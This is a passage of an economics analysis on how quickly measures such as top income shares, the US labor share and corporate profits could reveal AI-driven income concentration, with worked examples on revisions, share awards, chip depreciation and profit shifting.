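The largest pretax item is the partnership deduction described above. Auten and Splinter assign this untaxed income to people who report depreciation and similar deductions on their own returns. Only 5% of those deductions come from partnerships, although national accounts data indicate that partnerships generated all of the excess depreciation. Most of the rest come from sole proprietors, such as ride-share drivers and small shopkeepers. Piketty and colleagues instead assign the income to people who report partnership profits or losses.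 This is also an assumption, because corporations, foreigners and pension funds own some partnerships. When they varied the assumption, the top 1% still received between 55% and 72% of the income.

Piketty and colleagues have the better argument on this item. They also disagree with Auten and Splinter about government services. Auten and Splinter divide half of spending on defense, police, roads and schools equally, at $4,500 a person in 2019, which makes after-tax incomes look more equal. Piketty and colleagues' treatment leaves the distribution unchanged. This disagreement is of a different kind because no tax record can establish who benefits from defense spending, so the choice depends on what "income" should mean.

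Splinter had answered earlier criticism in December 2023, in a reply that the economics blog Marginal Revolution published as *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter*. He called the approach fundamentally data-driven and argued that alternative assumptions change the top 1% share little. Both teams have revised their work. Auten and Splinter separated legal deductions from tax evasion after criticism in 2020, and Piketty and colleagues have acknowledged and corrected two mistakes, over retirement income and consumption taxes. *Measuring Income Inequality*, a review by Clarke and Kopczuk, identifies the underlying tradeoff between tax data, which describe individuals but cover a shrinking part of income, and broader measures, which are harder to assign to individuals.

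### Does the dispute matter for an alarm?

The dispute matters less for spotting a sudden change than the 5.2-point gap suggests, because a method that always puts the top share too low or too high can still show a jump from one year to the next. Auten and Splinter's update through 2022, abstracted in The Unassuming Economist's *Income Inequality in the United States*, found that the top 1% share had risen by another percentage point since 2019, both before and after tax. Their after-tax share rose at least as much in those three years as in the previous 57. The two teams' pre-tax series for the top 0.01% are also very close when both use Piketty and colleagues' assumptions for the disputed items.

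The exception is a boom whose profits take a form that the two teams allocate differently, because analysts would then disagree about whether the top share had risen. Suppose AI generated new untaxed profit equal to 1% of national income, and each team allocated it as it allocated similar income in 2019. If the profit stayed inside C-corporations, the formula above gives a rise of about 0.14 points in the top 1% share under either method. If it were untaxed partnership income, Piketty and colleagues' figure would rise by almost half a point. Auten and Splinter's would fall slightly, because they would give the top 1% only 11% of the new income when its existing share was 13.8%.

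### Faster substitutes

| Substitute | Delay | Top wages | Top capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realtime Inequality | Two to three months after a quarter | Partly observed, through local industry averages | Extrapolated from the last tax data |
| World Inequality Database, newest years | Up to a year or more | Extrapolated | Extrapolated |
| Federal withholding | About a day | Observed, but only inside a national total | Mostly absent |
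| California income tax receipts | Days to weeks | Observed, but only inside a state total | Realized gains only, inside a state total |

The website Realtime Inequality estimates US income shares up to the top 0.01%. Blanchet, Saez and Zucman (2023) explain its method in *Real-Time Inequality*. They start with the latest annual file built from tax data, which assigns all national income to synthetic adults. They scale each type of income, such as wages, rent or corporate profit, to its newest total in the national accounts. They then adjust who has a job and how much workers earn, and simulate any new government payments.

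For high wages, the researchers use a quarterly payroll census that covers about 95% of US employees. The public version gives average pay in roughly a million cells, each combining a detailed industry, a county and public or private ownership. The researchers treat each cell as a worker earning its average pay, then correct for pay differences inside cells using a fixed relationship with past tax data. The resulting estimates track the top 1%'s share of wages closely back to 1976. A pay boom at AI companies, including share awards that employers report as wages, would raise the averages in a few Californian cells and could show up on the researchers' site within one or two quarters. But an average cannot show whether a raise went to 200 researchers or to the whole industry, and the site's researchers use a statistical curve to fill in the distribution inside the top 1%.

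The researchers treat capital income much more simply. They update total profits but assume that each group's share of them stays the same until new tax data arrive. Suppose corporate profits are 10% of national income and the top 0.01% receives a tenth of them, or 1% of national income. If AI raised profits to 12% of national income, the estimate would correctly rise to 1.2%. But if AI companies with few owners took business from widely held ones, total profits could stay at 10% while the group's share of them doubled. The group would then receive 2% of national income, but the estimate would still be 1%.

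Blanchet and colleagues defend the assumption with past data. Total profits can fall by 10% to 20% as a share of national income around a recession, while the portion going to the top 10% changes little from year to year. In retrospective tests, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in the top 1%'s income 89% of the time one year ahead and 93% two years ahead. Its largest errors came in 1987 and 1988, after the 1986 tax reform. This is good evidence for ordinary business cycles but weaker evidence for AI, because the tests stop at the top 1% and the method assumes there won't be changes such as the rise of a handful of new companies with concentrated ownership.

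The World Inequality Database publishes similar shares for many countries. Its annual series run to 2024, and Our World in Data's *Income shares of the richest* (2026) lists the next update as expected in June 2027. Some of the database's figures in the *World Inequality Report 2026* extend to 2025. However, the report's *Technical Notes for Figures and Tables* (Andreescu, Brassac and colleagues, 2025) are dated December 11, 2025, before anyone had filed a US tax return for that year. The 2025 values must therefore be projections, which cannot reveal a change in that year.

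Tax receipts record payments by rich people within days, but only as part of a total. Fox (2026), in *Tax Receipts Are Up, Which Means Inequality Is Too*, called booming income tax receipts one of the easiest signs of rising inequality, because high earners pay higher rates and the same income therefore produces more tax when it goes to them. In 2022 the top 1% paid an average rate of 23.1% and the bottom half paid 3.7%. At those rates, moving $100 billion of income from the bottom half to the top 1% would raise about $19 billion in additional tax, less than 1% of that year's $2.1 trillion of income tax. Job growth or inflation could easily increase receipts by that much.

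Changes in tax law also make tax data harder to interpret. Thomson Reuters reports that the 2025 tax act made more than 100 changes to the tax code, many of them retroactive to that year. The Treasury's daily withholding figure combines income tax with payroll taxes on ordinary wages, and it misses most capital gains because they are not subject to withholding.

California's tax receipts are more useful for tracking gains from AI because so many of the people likely to make them live and pay tax there. Analysts can also compare a jump in withholding with a known event, as the state's Legislative Analyst's Office did within two weeks of Anthropic's listing. The link to AI is much clearer than in any national top share. But the receipts miss the gains of founders who don't sell their shares, and most of the gains of those who move to Texas before selling.

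## How quickly and reliably does the labor share move?

The labor share can fall in the same quarter that workers lose wages, and the first figure comes out about five weeks after the quarter ends. But that figure can be wrong by as much as the share normally moves in a quarter. AI income is also still small compared with the whole economy. The US labor share reached a record low in 2026, but even if every dollar of Anthropic's revenue had replaced a dollar of American wages, that would explain only about a sixth of the share's fall over the year to the second quarter.

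### Two official measures

*Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), covers the nonfarm business sector, which produces about 76% of US GDP and excludes government, nonprofit organizations, farms and owner-occupied housing. The BLS calculates the labor share by dividing workers' compensation by the value of the sector's output. Compensation means wages and salaries plus benefits and the employer's payroll taxes.

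BEA's ratio covers the whole economy. It divides the compensation of all employees by gross domestic income (GDI), the total income that people, companies and governments earn from producing GDP.

For the third quarter of 2026, the BLS share was 52.7% and the BEA ratio was 49.6%. The BLS share is higher partly because it includes an estimate of self-employed people's labor income. BEA counts only employees' compensation in the numerator, although GDI includes the income of the self-employed. GDI also includes rent, which involves almost no wages. Government and nonprofits narrow the gap because payroll makes up most of their measured output.

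The denominators also come from different data. GDP and GDI should be equal, since everything a buyer spends is income to someone, but the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates them separately. For the third quarter of 2025, BEA (2025) first estimated that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% and real GDI at 2.4%. CEPR's *Strong Third Quarter GDP With Some Caveats* attributes the gap to measurement error. With a gap that size, the choice of denominator alone can change a labor share's measured quarterly movement by about 0.25 percentage points.

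### The fall in 2025 and 2026

BLS does not state the share for every past quarter in its releases, but its other figures are enough to calculate it. Unit labor costs are compensation divided by real output, and the price index for output is the value of output divided by real output. Therefore

labor share = constant × unit labor costs / output price index

Scaling this ratio to match the published 52.9% for the second quarter of 2026 gives the path in the August 2026 vintage.

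| Quarter | BLS labor share, August 2026 vintage |
|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 55.4% |
| Q2 2025 | 54.7% |
| Q3 2025 | 54.3% |
| Q4 2025 | 54.2% |
| Q1 2026 | 53.7% |
| Q2 2026 | 52.9% |

In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised the last figure to 52.8%. In its newest release, from December 8, it reported 52.7% for the third quarter, which it described as the lowest level since the series began in 1947. The share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*).

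The BEA ratio has also fallen, from 53.0% in 2021 to 51.4% in 2024 and 50.9% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 with a ratio below half. The 1929 ratio was 49.5% in the BEA's December 2025 vintage.

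### What counts as labor income

A self-employed person's income is partly a reward for work and partly a return on the business. BLS splits it by assuming the self-employed earn the same hourly compensation as employees in their sector. Suppose an AI consultant with her own firm earns $500,000 for 2,000 hours of work, and employees in the sector receive $60 an hour. BLS would count $120,000 as labor income and $380,000 as capital income. BEA's ratio would count none of it as labor income. If she took a job at the same pay, both measures would count the whole $500,000 as labor income.

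A shift from employment to business ownership can lower the labor share even if nobody's income changes. Tabarrok (2026) suggests in *The Labor Share Fell. So What?* that some of the long decline could come from counting business owners' labor income as capital income.

Both official measures are also gross of depreciation, meaning their denominators include income that only covers the wear and obsolescence of equipment. National income excludes depreciation. In the third quarter of 2025, employees received $15.75 trillion out of national income of $25.6 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), or 61.5%, about ten points above the BEA ratio. This matters for AI because its hardware loses value quickly. If companies spend more of their income on replacing old chips, the gross labor share can fall without any increase in what owners have left. A net measure is better for judging whether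 owners are gaining, although it relies on estimates of how fast the chips lose value.

Housing affects only the BEA ratio. National accounts treat homeowners as landlords who rent to themselves and count the net income as part of GDI. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (Long, 2026) finds that rental income grew 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries grew 68%. Expensive housing can thus lower the ratio without any change in how companies divide their income.

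Taxes on production and imports, which include sales taxes and tariffs, are in the denominator of both measures, and Long finds that they grew by 87% over the same period. In a business sector with $100 of output, $54 might go to workers, $8 to these taxes and $38 to capital. If new tariffs add $1 to prices, output rises to $101 and the labor share falls from 54% to 53.5%, although capital still receives $38.

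### Share awards

When employees exercise ordinary stock options or receive shares they have earned, US tax law generally treats the value at that moment as pay. Employers report it on payroll records, and the national accounts count it as compensation. Neither includes any later rise in the share price.

If Anthropic's staff exercised all their options within a year at the closing price from the first day of trading, they would gain about $170 billion. If all of it counted as pay and reduced recorded profits by the same amount, GDI would stay at about $31 trillion and the BEA ratio would rise by about 0.5 points, enough to offset its entire fall between 2024 and 2025. The higher labor share would make the economy look better for workers in general, even though the gains had gone to a few thousand people.

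This is an upper limit, because staff will probably exercise their options over several years and the tax treatment of some options keeps them off payroll records. But GDI for a single quarter is only about $8 trillion. California's receipts so far imply less than $8 billion of taxable income, and even that could raise the ratio for the fourth quarter of 2026 by up to 0.1 percentage points.

BEA's early wage estimates rely on a monthly employer survey that does not collect data on stock awards. BEA replaces these estimates months later using fuller payroll records. A boom in stock-based pay could therefore first appear as an upward revision to a labor share that analysts had already reported as falling.

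### Revisions as large as the quarterly change

| Quarter | First published | Later vintage |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 53.8% (March 2026) | About 54.2% (August 2026) |
| Q1 2026 | 54.1% (May 2026) | 53.7% (June 2026) |
| Q2 2026 | 52.9% (August 2026) | 52.8% (September 2026) |

In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published a labor share of 53.8% for the last quarter of 2025, then a record low. The first figure for the next quarter was 54.1%, which Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website, reported as the lowest on record because BLS had by then raised its figure for the previous quarter. Comparing the two published figures would have wrongly suggested that the labor share had risen. Quartz (2026) reported that within a month BLS had lowered the 54.1% figure to 53.7%.

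That revision of 0.4 points was larger than the changes between consecutive quarters of 2024, which were only 0.1 or 0.2 points. It was almost as large as the average quarterly fall of 0.5 points between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. One quarter's first estimate is therefore weak evidence that the share has changed direction.

Much of the unreliability comes from early estimates of pay. For the second quarter of 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of annualized growth in hourly compensation from 4.3% to 1.1%, and in unit labor costs from 1.0% to −2.9%. With prices unchanged, a revision of that size lowers the estimated labor share by about half a percentage point.

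BLS also revises its output estimates. In its December 2026 release, it raised third-quarter output growth by 1.2 points and changed growth in unit labor costs from −0.7% to −2.0%, both at annual rates. The published labor share for the second quarter, 52.8%, is probably out of date. The revised annual rate means that unit labor costs fell by about 0.5% during the third quarter. If output prices did not fall, the labor share must have dropped by at least 0.25 points, not the 0.1 points between the two published figures. Since the third-quarter share was 52.7%, the second-quarter share must now be about 53% or higher.

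BEA's ratio has a similar problem over longer periods. In the December 2025 vintage, wages were 42.8% of GDI in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and supplements such as health insurance and pension contributions were another 9.1%. Together they made 51.9%, slightly above the 51.7% for 2022. By September 2026, BEA had revised the 2024 figure down to 51.4% and left 2022 at 51.7%. A slight rise had become a slight fall. (The figure for 2022 had itself been 52.2% in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's October 2023 vintage.)

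Revisions may also explain part of the latest drop. In May, Greg Ip of the *Wall Street Journal* calculated a ratio of 51% for the first quarter of 2026, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2026). The third-quarter figure of 49.6% is 1.4 points lower, but BEA's annual revision came between the two.

Longer comparisons are more reliable if all the figures come from the same data release. The BLS share fell by about 1.8 points over the year to the second quarter of 2026, more than four times the June revision. A warning system based on the four-quarter change would respond more slowly than one based on the newest quarter, but it would raise far fewer false alarms.

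### When the figures do not arrive

BLS normally publishes its first figure about 36 days after the quarter ends and revises it a month later. BEA's ratio takes about eight weeks, because BEA publishes GDI later than its first GDP estimate.

The 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 delayed the BLS release for the third quarter by two months (Fleming, *U.S. Productivity Growth Rebounds in 2025 Third Quarter*). It came out on January 8, 2026, 100 days after the quarter ended. BLS calculates the labor share from other agencies' data as well as its own, so it had to wait for all of the data. The delays continued after the government reopened. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) scheduled its first fourth-quarter GDP estimate for February 20, and BLS published its labor share for that quarter on March 5, about a month later than usual.

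### How large must AI income become?

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year. Suppose customers spent all of it to replace American workers, saved one dollar of wages for each dollar they paid, and the workers found no other jobs. With total income unchanged at $31 trillion, the BEA ratio would fall by 0.22 points. Nonfarm business output is about 76% as large, or $23.6 trillion, so the BLS share would fall by 0.29 points.

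The table converts this and several other changes into dollars, using the same two denominators throughout.

| Change | Billions of dollars a year | BEA ratio, points | BLS share, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue replaces wages one for one | 68 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| June 2026 revision to Q1 2026 | 94 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Revision to the BEA ratio for 2024 | 155 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| One-point fall in the BLS share | 236 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
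| Actual fall in the BLS share, Q2 2025 to Q2 2026 | 424 | 1.37 | 1.80 |

Even on this extreme assumption, Anthropic's effect would be smaller than an ordinary revision. A one-point fall within a year is a reasonable minimum for a noticeable change, since it is more than twice the June revision. AI revenue would have to reach about $236 billion a year to cause it, 3.5 times Anthropic's current rate. A one-point fall in the BEA ratio would take $310 billion, 4.6 times the current rate.

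But revenue is not a ceiling on lost wages. Companies replace workers because AI is cheaper, so a dollar spent on AI could eliminate several dollars of pay. Much of the revenue, on the other hand, comes from uses that help workers or do things nobody was paid to do before, and some comes from customers abroad. A more general version is

fall in labor share, in points = 100 × f × m × A / Y

where A is annual AI revenue, f is the fraction of it that customers spend on replacing American workers, m is the wages lost for each of those dollars, and Y is GDI or business output. If f is a quarter and m is 1, a one-point fall in the BLS share would require revenue of about $940 billion. If f is a half and m is 3, about $157 billion would be enough. The formula ignores replacement jobs and any wages the AI industry itself pays, both of which would reduce the fall.

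Anthropic's revenue has been growing more than tenfold a year. It is only one company, but even much slower growth could take total AI revenue past most of these thresholds within a year or two. The labor share is a poor detector of AI at the current scale, but it may soon become a better one.

### Is a falling labor share the surest sign of AI agents?

Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor’s Share of Income* (2026), a July commentary by the economist Joel Prakken, calls a falling labor share the "surefire marker" that companies are adopting AI agents. The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly companies switch between labor and capital when their relative cost changes. If σ is this elasticity,

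capital income / labor income = constant × (wage / cost of capital)^(σ − 1)

Suppose a company spends $20 on AI for every $80 it spends on workers, and the price of AI halves. If σ is 1, the company doubles its use of AI relative to workers, and the split stays at 20 to 80. If σ is 2, it uses four times as much AI relative to workers and spends $40 on AI for every $80 on workers, so labor's share of the spending falls from 80% to 67%. Prakken argues that σ was historically close to 1, that AI agents raise it because they can almost perfectly replace some workers, and that the price of AI is falling fast.

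The logic is sound, but it shows only that AI agents should lower the labor share, which could also fall for other reasons. By Prakken's account, the share fell by about eight points between 2000 and 2022, before companies had AI agents in the modern sense. Prakken suggests that an early form of "agentic capital" from the dot-com era could explain this, but that stretches the term considerably. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by New York Fed economists, finds that the decline since the pandemic broadly follows the pattern of earlier business cycles.

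Prakken also found that the marker had not yet appeared. With taxes on production and imports excluded from the denominator, the labor share did not decline between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. Excluding these taxes is sensible given the recent surge in tariffs. In the example with $100 of output, the adjusted labor share is 54/92, or 58.7%, both before and after the new tariff.

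The figures since then are harder to explain this way. The BLS share fell by about another point between the first and third quarters of 2026. To cause that alone, production taxes would have had to rise by around $450 billion a year within six months, which is implausible. The adjusted share has therefore probably started to fall too, and corporate profits rose strongly over the same two quarters. By Prakken's test, this would count as evidence of AI agents at work.

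The labor share's one-point fall in two quarters is weak evidence so far of AI-driven concentration. The fall is equivalent to $236 billion a year of lost wages, so AI could explain most of it only if each dollar of AI spending had eliminated several dollars of pay, or if other AI companies had displaced far more labor than Anthropic. The labor share can also miss concentration that does occur. It would not move if AI agents replaced $100 billion of ordinary wages while AI companies' staff received $100 billion in stock awards.

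## Would profits and returns on capital move first?

Share prices can react to AI news the same day, and listed companies report their profits within weeks of a quarter's end. National profit figures take about eight weeks, three weeks longer than the first labor share figure, but in 2026 their movements were much larger than the later revisions to them. None of these figures shows which people receive the money. AI developers' own profits are a poor early sign, because developers can make losses while their suppliers, customers and investors gain.

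### Four measures of what capital earns

Suppose a cloud company owns $100 billion of AI servers. In one year, its value added (sales minus purchases from other businesses) is $50 billion. It pays its staff $15 billion and its servers lose $20 billion of value, which leaves a profit of $15 billion. It pays $2 billion in dividends, and the total value of its shares rises from $200 billion to $300 billion.

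| Measure | Formula | In the example | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit share | Profit / value added (for a country, profits / GDP) | 30% | Eight weeks after the quarter, for the US |
| Accounting return on capital | Profit / book value of capital | 15% | Weeks after the quarter |
| Market return | (Dividends + change in share value) / starting share value | 51% | Same day, if listed |
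| Economic rent | Profit − required return × capital | $7 billion, if investors require 8% | No official figure |

The profit share is narrower than the capital share, which also includes interest and rental income. Economic rent is the profit above the return needed to attract the capital, so it comes closest to measuring the reward for market power or scarcity. But nobody can observe that return directly. If investors in the cloud company required 12% instead of 8%, its economic rent would fall from $7 billion to $3 billion.

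National profit figures combine the ordinary return on capital with economic rent, or pure profit. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a Cleveland Fed working paper by Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), separates the two in a model of the US economy. After paying workers and the full rental cost of all capital, companies in the model keep 4.2% of output as pure profit, far below corporate profits as a share of GDP.

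The market return moves first because share prices reflect the profits investors expect in later years. Once prices have adjusted, it stops being informative, because returns can be ordinary while companies continue to earn very large rents. Someone who buys the cloud company at $300 billion pays $20 for each dollar of annual profit and may earn only an ordinary return from then on, since the earlier shareholders have already collected the gain.

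### Comparing the return on capital with growth

Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* made the comparison between r, the average annual return on capital, and g, the growth rate of the economy, famous. If r is 5% and g is 1.5%, owners who reinvest 30% of their returns keep pace with the economy, and those who reinvest more pull ahead. The return also links wealth to the capital share:

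capital share = r × (value of capital / annual income)

With capital worth six years of income and a return of 5%, the capital share is 30%.

The gap between the return on capital (r) and the economy's growth rate (g) is a slow and ambiguous indicator of AI-driven concentration because AI could raise both. If r rose from 5% to 10% and g from 1.5% to 8%, the gap would shrink from 3.5 points to 2. But capital's share of income would double from 30% to 60% if capital were still worth six years of income.

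An average return also doesn't show who earns the higher returns. If 99% of a country's capital earns 4% and the other 1% doubles in value, the average return is only about 5%, but the owners of that 1% now hold almost 2% of the country's wealth. Piketty found a persistent difference in returns among American university endowments between 1980 and 2010. Endowments under $100 million earned 6.2% a year after inflation, while those of Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned 10.2%.

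### The jump in US profits in 2026

US corporate profits rose by $206.0 billion, at an annual rate, in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). They rose even more in the second quarter, by an initial estimate of $400.9 billion in the bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). Batten (2026), in *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate; Corporate Profits Surged*, calculated that second-quarter profits were up 9.1% from the previous quarter and 22.8% from a year earlier.

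Five weeks later, the Bureau of Economic Analysis cut the second-quarter increase in profits by $16.9 billion, to $384.0 billion, in *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). The revision was only 4% of the original increase, even though it came with the annual update of the national accounts. By contrast, the June revision to the labor share was almost as large as its average quarterly fall. One quarter is a small sample, but on this evidence the early profit figures gave the clearer signal.

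Profits also change more in percentage terms, because they start from a smaller base. If 1% of GDP moved from wages to profits, wages would fall by about 2% and profits would rise by about 7%.

The profit share depends on the definition of profit. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026), a short news item, reports third-quarter earnings of $4.42 trillion, up 23% over a year while GDP grew 6%. That implies a share of about 11.5% a year earlier. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's increases and Batten's percentages imply a larger total of roughly $5 trillion, or 15% of GDP. Corporate income tax may explain the difference.

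The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a related figure for nonfinancial corporations, unit profits, which are profits divided by real output. On September 3, it reported that unit profits rose at an annual rate of 43.0% in the second quarter of 2026, or about 9.4% within the quarter. That was the fastest rise since the second quarter of 2021, well before ChatGPT was released.

Higher selling prices probably produced most of the second-quarter jump. Labor costs per unit of output barely changed, while consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 5.3%, or 3.6% without food and energy. Energy producers may therefore have earned much of the extra profit. The third quarter fits an AI explanation better. Inflation slowed, but unit profits still rose at a 16.9% rate because output per hour grew at an 8.9% rate and labor costs per unit fell at a 4.9% rate, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.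 However, a strong rise in demand can also raise output per hour and lower unit labor costs, since companies often increase output before they hire.

The increase is also too large to attribute easily to AI sellers alone. Annual profits rose by $590 billion over the two quarters, more than eight times Anthropic's annualized revenue of $68 billion.

### Losses at the developer, profits at its suppliers

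Anthropic's revenue grew more than tenfold in the year to the first half of 2026, but it still had an operating loss of $693 million. The national accounts leave out the far larger charge on its convertible notes, because their measure of profit excludes gains and losses on financial holdings. Anthropic therefore probably subtracted slightly from measured US profits, even though its investors made gains.

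Much of a developer's revenue passes to cloud companies and chipmakers. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) put worldwide revenue in 2025 at about $180 billion for AI chips and $72 billion for AI applications, models, tools and the AI part of cloud computing combined. Chipmakers' profits were therefore likely to grow before developers' did.

Price competition also holds down developers' profits. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it charged an average of $1.37 per million input and output tokens (the pieces of text that models process), compared with $9 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a developer has to cut its price by a quarter each year, it must sell a third more tokens each year to maintain its revenue. Customers benefit through lower costs or higher profits of their own.

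Depreciation makes the profits of companies that own AI chips hard to compare. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips and earns $4 billion a year from them before depreciation. If it spreads the cost evenly over the chips' useful life, its reported profit depends heavily on how long it assumes the chips will last.

| Assumed life | Annual depreciation | Reported profit | Return on the $10 billion in year one |
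|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $3.33 billion | $0.67 billion | 7% |
| 4 years | $2.50 billion | $1.50 billion | 15% |
| 6 years | $1.67 billion | $2.33 billion | 23% |

The chips, customers and cash are identical in every row. If the company assumes six years but the chips become worthless after three, it reports $7 billion of profit over those three years and must then write off $5 billion. Companies disagree about how long servers last. In their annual reports for 2024, Meta lengthened the assumed life of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened that of some servers from six years to five.

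The Bureau of Economic Analysis replaces the depreciation that companies report with its own estimates, so a company cannot raise measured national profits by assuming a longer life for its equipment. But the agency's estimates could be wrong for AI chips. Luduvice and Pinheiro assume that AI hardware loses 15.6% of its value a year, which leaves 60% after three years. At the 30% rate in Albrecht's example, 34% would be left.

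An investment boom can raise total profits even if the investment turns out badly. Suppose the $10 billion of chips cost the chipmaker $3 billion to produce. It records a $7 billion profit at the sale, while a buyer that assumes a six-year life records an expense of only $1.67 billion in the first year. Together, the two companies report an extra $5.3 billion of profit that year even if the chips earn nothing. They then report lower profits for five years and end up $3 billion worse off. Some of the 2026 rise in US profits could have come from this difference in timing, and that part would reflect spending on AI rather than returns from it.

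### AI capital's income share and rental price

Bontadini and colleagues propose two measures designed for AI. One is the share of income earned by AI capital, meaning the software, data and computing equipment that AI systems use. The other is the change in the rental price of that capital, which is the cost of using one unit of it for a year. With the signs that follow from their definitions, the rental price is

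rental price = P × (ρ + δ + π)

where P is the price of AI capital of constant quality, ρ is the required return after inflation, δ is depreciation, and π is how fast AI capital becomes cheaper relative to what its users sell. (Their preliminary draft has a minus sign before π, but a falling price is a loss that the owner must recover from the user.)

For example, a $1,000 server rents for $506 a year if the required return is 8%, depreciation is 15.6% and the server's price falls 27% a year. A year later, an equally good server costs $730 and rents for $369, so the rental price has also fallen by 27%. Bontadini and colleagues rely on this link when they use what developers charge for their models to estimate the fall in the price of AI capital.

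The price index covers 21 model releases between March 2023 and March 2026. The price per token fell by 24.5% a year, but the uncertainty range runs from a 46% fall to a 6% rise. Dividing the price by each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, gives a fall of 38.5% a year, with a range of 14% to 56%.

The direction is believable, but the exact rate is not very informative. The index has no natural zero, so dividing by it is somewhat arbitrary. GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 130, which makes GPT-5 count as only 15% better. The researchers also exclude DeepSeek's R1 from the trend because its price reflected a market-entry strategy, although cheap entrants are one way prices fall. They date GPT-5 to January 2026, but OpenAI released it in August 2025.

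Luduvice and Pinheiro compare the release prices of AI chips, adjusted for speed, memory and power, and find that they fell 97% between 2013 and 2024.

| | Bontadini and colleagues | Luduvice and Pinheiro |
|---|---|---|
| Product priced | Use of AI models | AI chips |
| Period | 2023 to 2026 | 2013 to 2024 |
| Annual fall, adjusted for quality | 38.5% | 27% |
| Income share of AI capital | No separate estimate | 1.3% of output, in a model |
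| Elasticity of substitution | Below 1, for digital capital and labor | 0.89, for AI and a mix of skilled labor and equipment |

The two rates of decline are compatible, since better software can lower the price of AI services faster than chips alone can. The 1.3% is less certain. Luduvice and Pinheiro use computers and related equipment as a stand-in for AI when they estimate how it combines with other inputs. For their separate estimate of the AI capital stock, they count money flowing into AI companies, including mergers, which change who owns capital without creating any.

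A fall in the rental price of AI capital can slightly reduce its owners' share of total income. When Luduvice and Pinheiro halve that price in their model, companies end up with 89% more AI capital. Each unit earns half as much, so total income from AI capital falls by about 5%, and its share of output falls from 1.3% to 1.2%. When they instead double the importance of AI in production, the share rises to about 2.4%. A rising share would therefore suggest that AI was taking over more kinds of work, not just getting cheaper.

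Inequality could grow even while AI capital's share fell. In the experiment with halved prices, consumption rises by 1.8% for college-educated workers, 0.7% for business owners and 0.4% for other workers. An analyst who tracked only AI capital's income would miss that widening gap.

Bontadini and colleagues reach a similar result for digital capital in general, using data on nine industries in twelve countries. In their simulation, a 10% annual fall in the price of digital capital raises the labor share, the opposite of what Prakken predicts for AI agents. But their data end in 2019, before AI agents, and they accept that AI could make substitution much easier, so their result may not hold for agents.

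Of the three sources of error that Bontadini and colleagues name, cloud computing is the largest for their income share measure. Suppose a law firm has sales of $100 million, pays its lawyers $60 million and rents AI for $10 million. The national accounts treat the rental as an ordinary purchase, so the firm's value added is $90 million, its labor share is 67% and AI capital appears to earn nothing at the firm. If the firm owned equivalent equipment, its value added would be $100 million and its labor share 60%. The error roughly cancels out across the whole economy, because the $10 million appears as the AI supplier's income. But it makes AI's returns look more concentrated in the technology industry than they are, and AI's spread to other industries look slower than it is.

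Official price indexes cause another error because they miss most of the improvement in AI models. The last error comes from the few companies that make most AI investments, whose behavior can dominate national totals and be mistaken for a change across the economy. In the researchers' US data, the income share of digital capital has risen sharply since 2017, mainly among software producers. Those data stop in 2024 and do not separate AI from other software, so they cannot yet serve as an early warning. Developers' posted prices are available on the day of a release, but they indicate how fast AI may spread, not who will gain.

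### Profits booked in another country

US corporate profits include what American companies earn through foreign subsidiaries, minus what foreign companies earn in the United States. Gross domestic income (GDI) counts only income from production inside the country. Batten reports that domestic profits rose 9.9% and foreign profits 3.5% in the second quarter of 2026, after foreign profits fell 10.4% in the first. Total profits rose 9.1% in the second quarter, which implies that foreign profits were about an eighth of the total.

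Suppose an American AI company moved its software rights to an Irish subsidiary, and $100 billion of annual profit moved with them. US GDI would fall from $31 trillion to $30.9 trillion, and employees' share of it would rise from 49.6% to almost 49.8%. Total US corporate profits would not change, because the company would still own the subsidiary. The company's shareholders and their gains would also stay the same.

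The effect on a small country would be far larger. In an economy with $600 billion of GDP and $200 billion of wages, an extra $100 billion of profit would cut the labor share from 33% to 29% without lowering anyone's wages. Something similar happened in Ireland, where GDP grew by 26% in 2015 on the first estimate, largely because multinationals had moved intellectual property and other assets there. Ireland's statistics office now publishes a modified measure of national income that removes much of the distortion.

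Profit from AI chip exports can also be recorded in one country but belong to investors in another. If TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, earns more from AI chips while its wage bill hardly changes, Taiwan's profit share rises and its labor share falls. But foreign investors own most of TSMC's shares. National income statistics deduct the dividends paid to them, but generally not the retained profits that belong to investors with stakes below 10%. Taiwan's national income therefore includes part of the foreign investors' gain.

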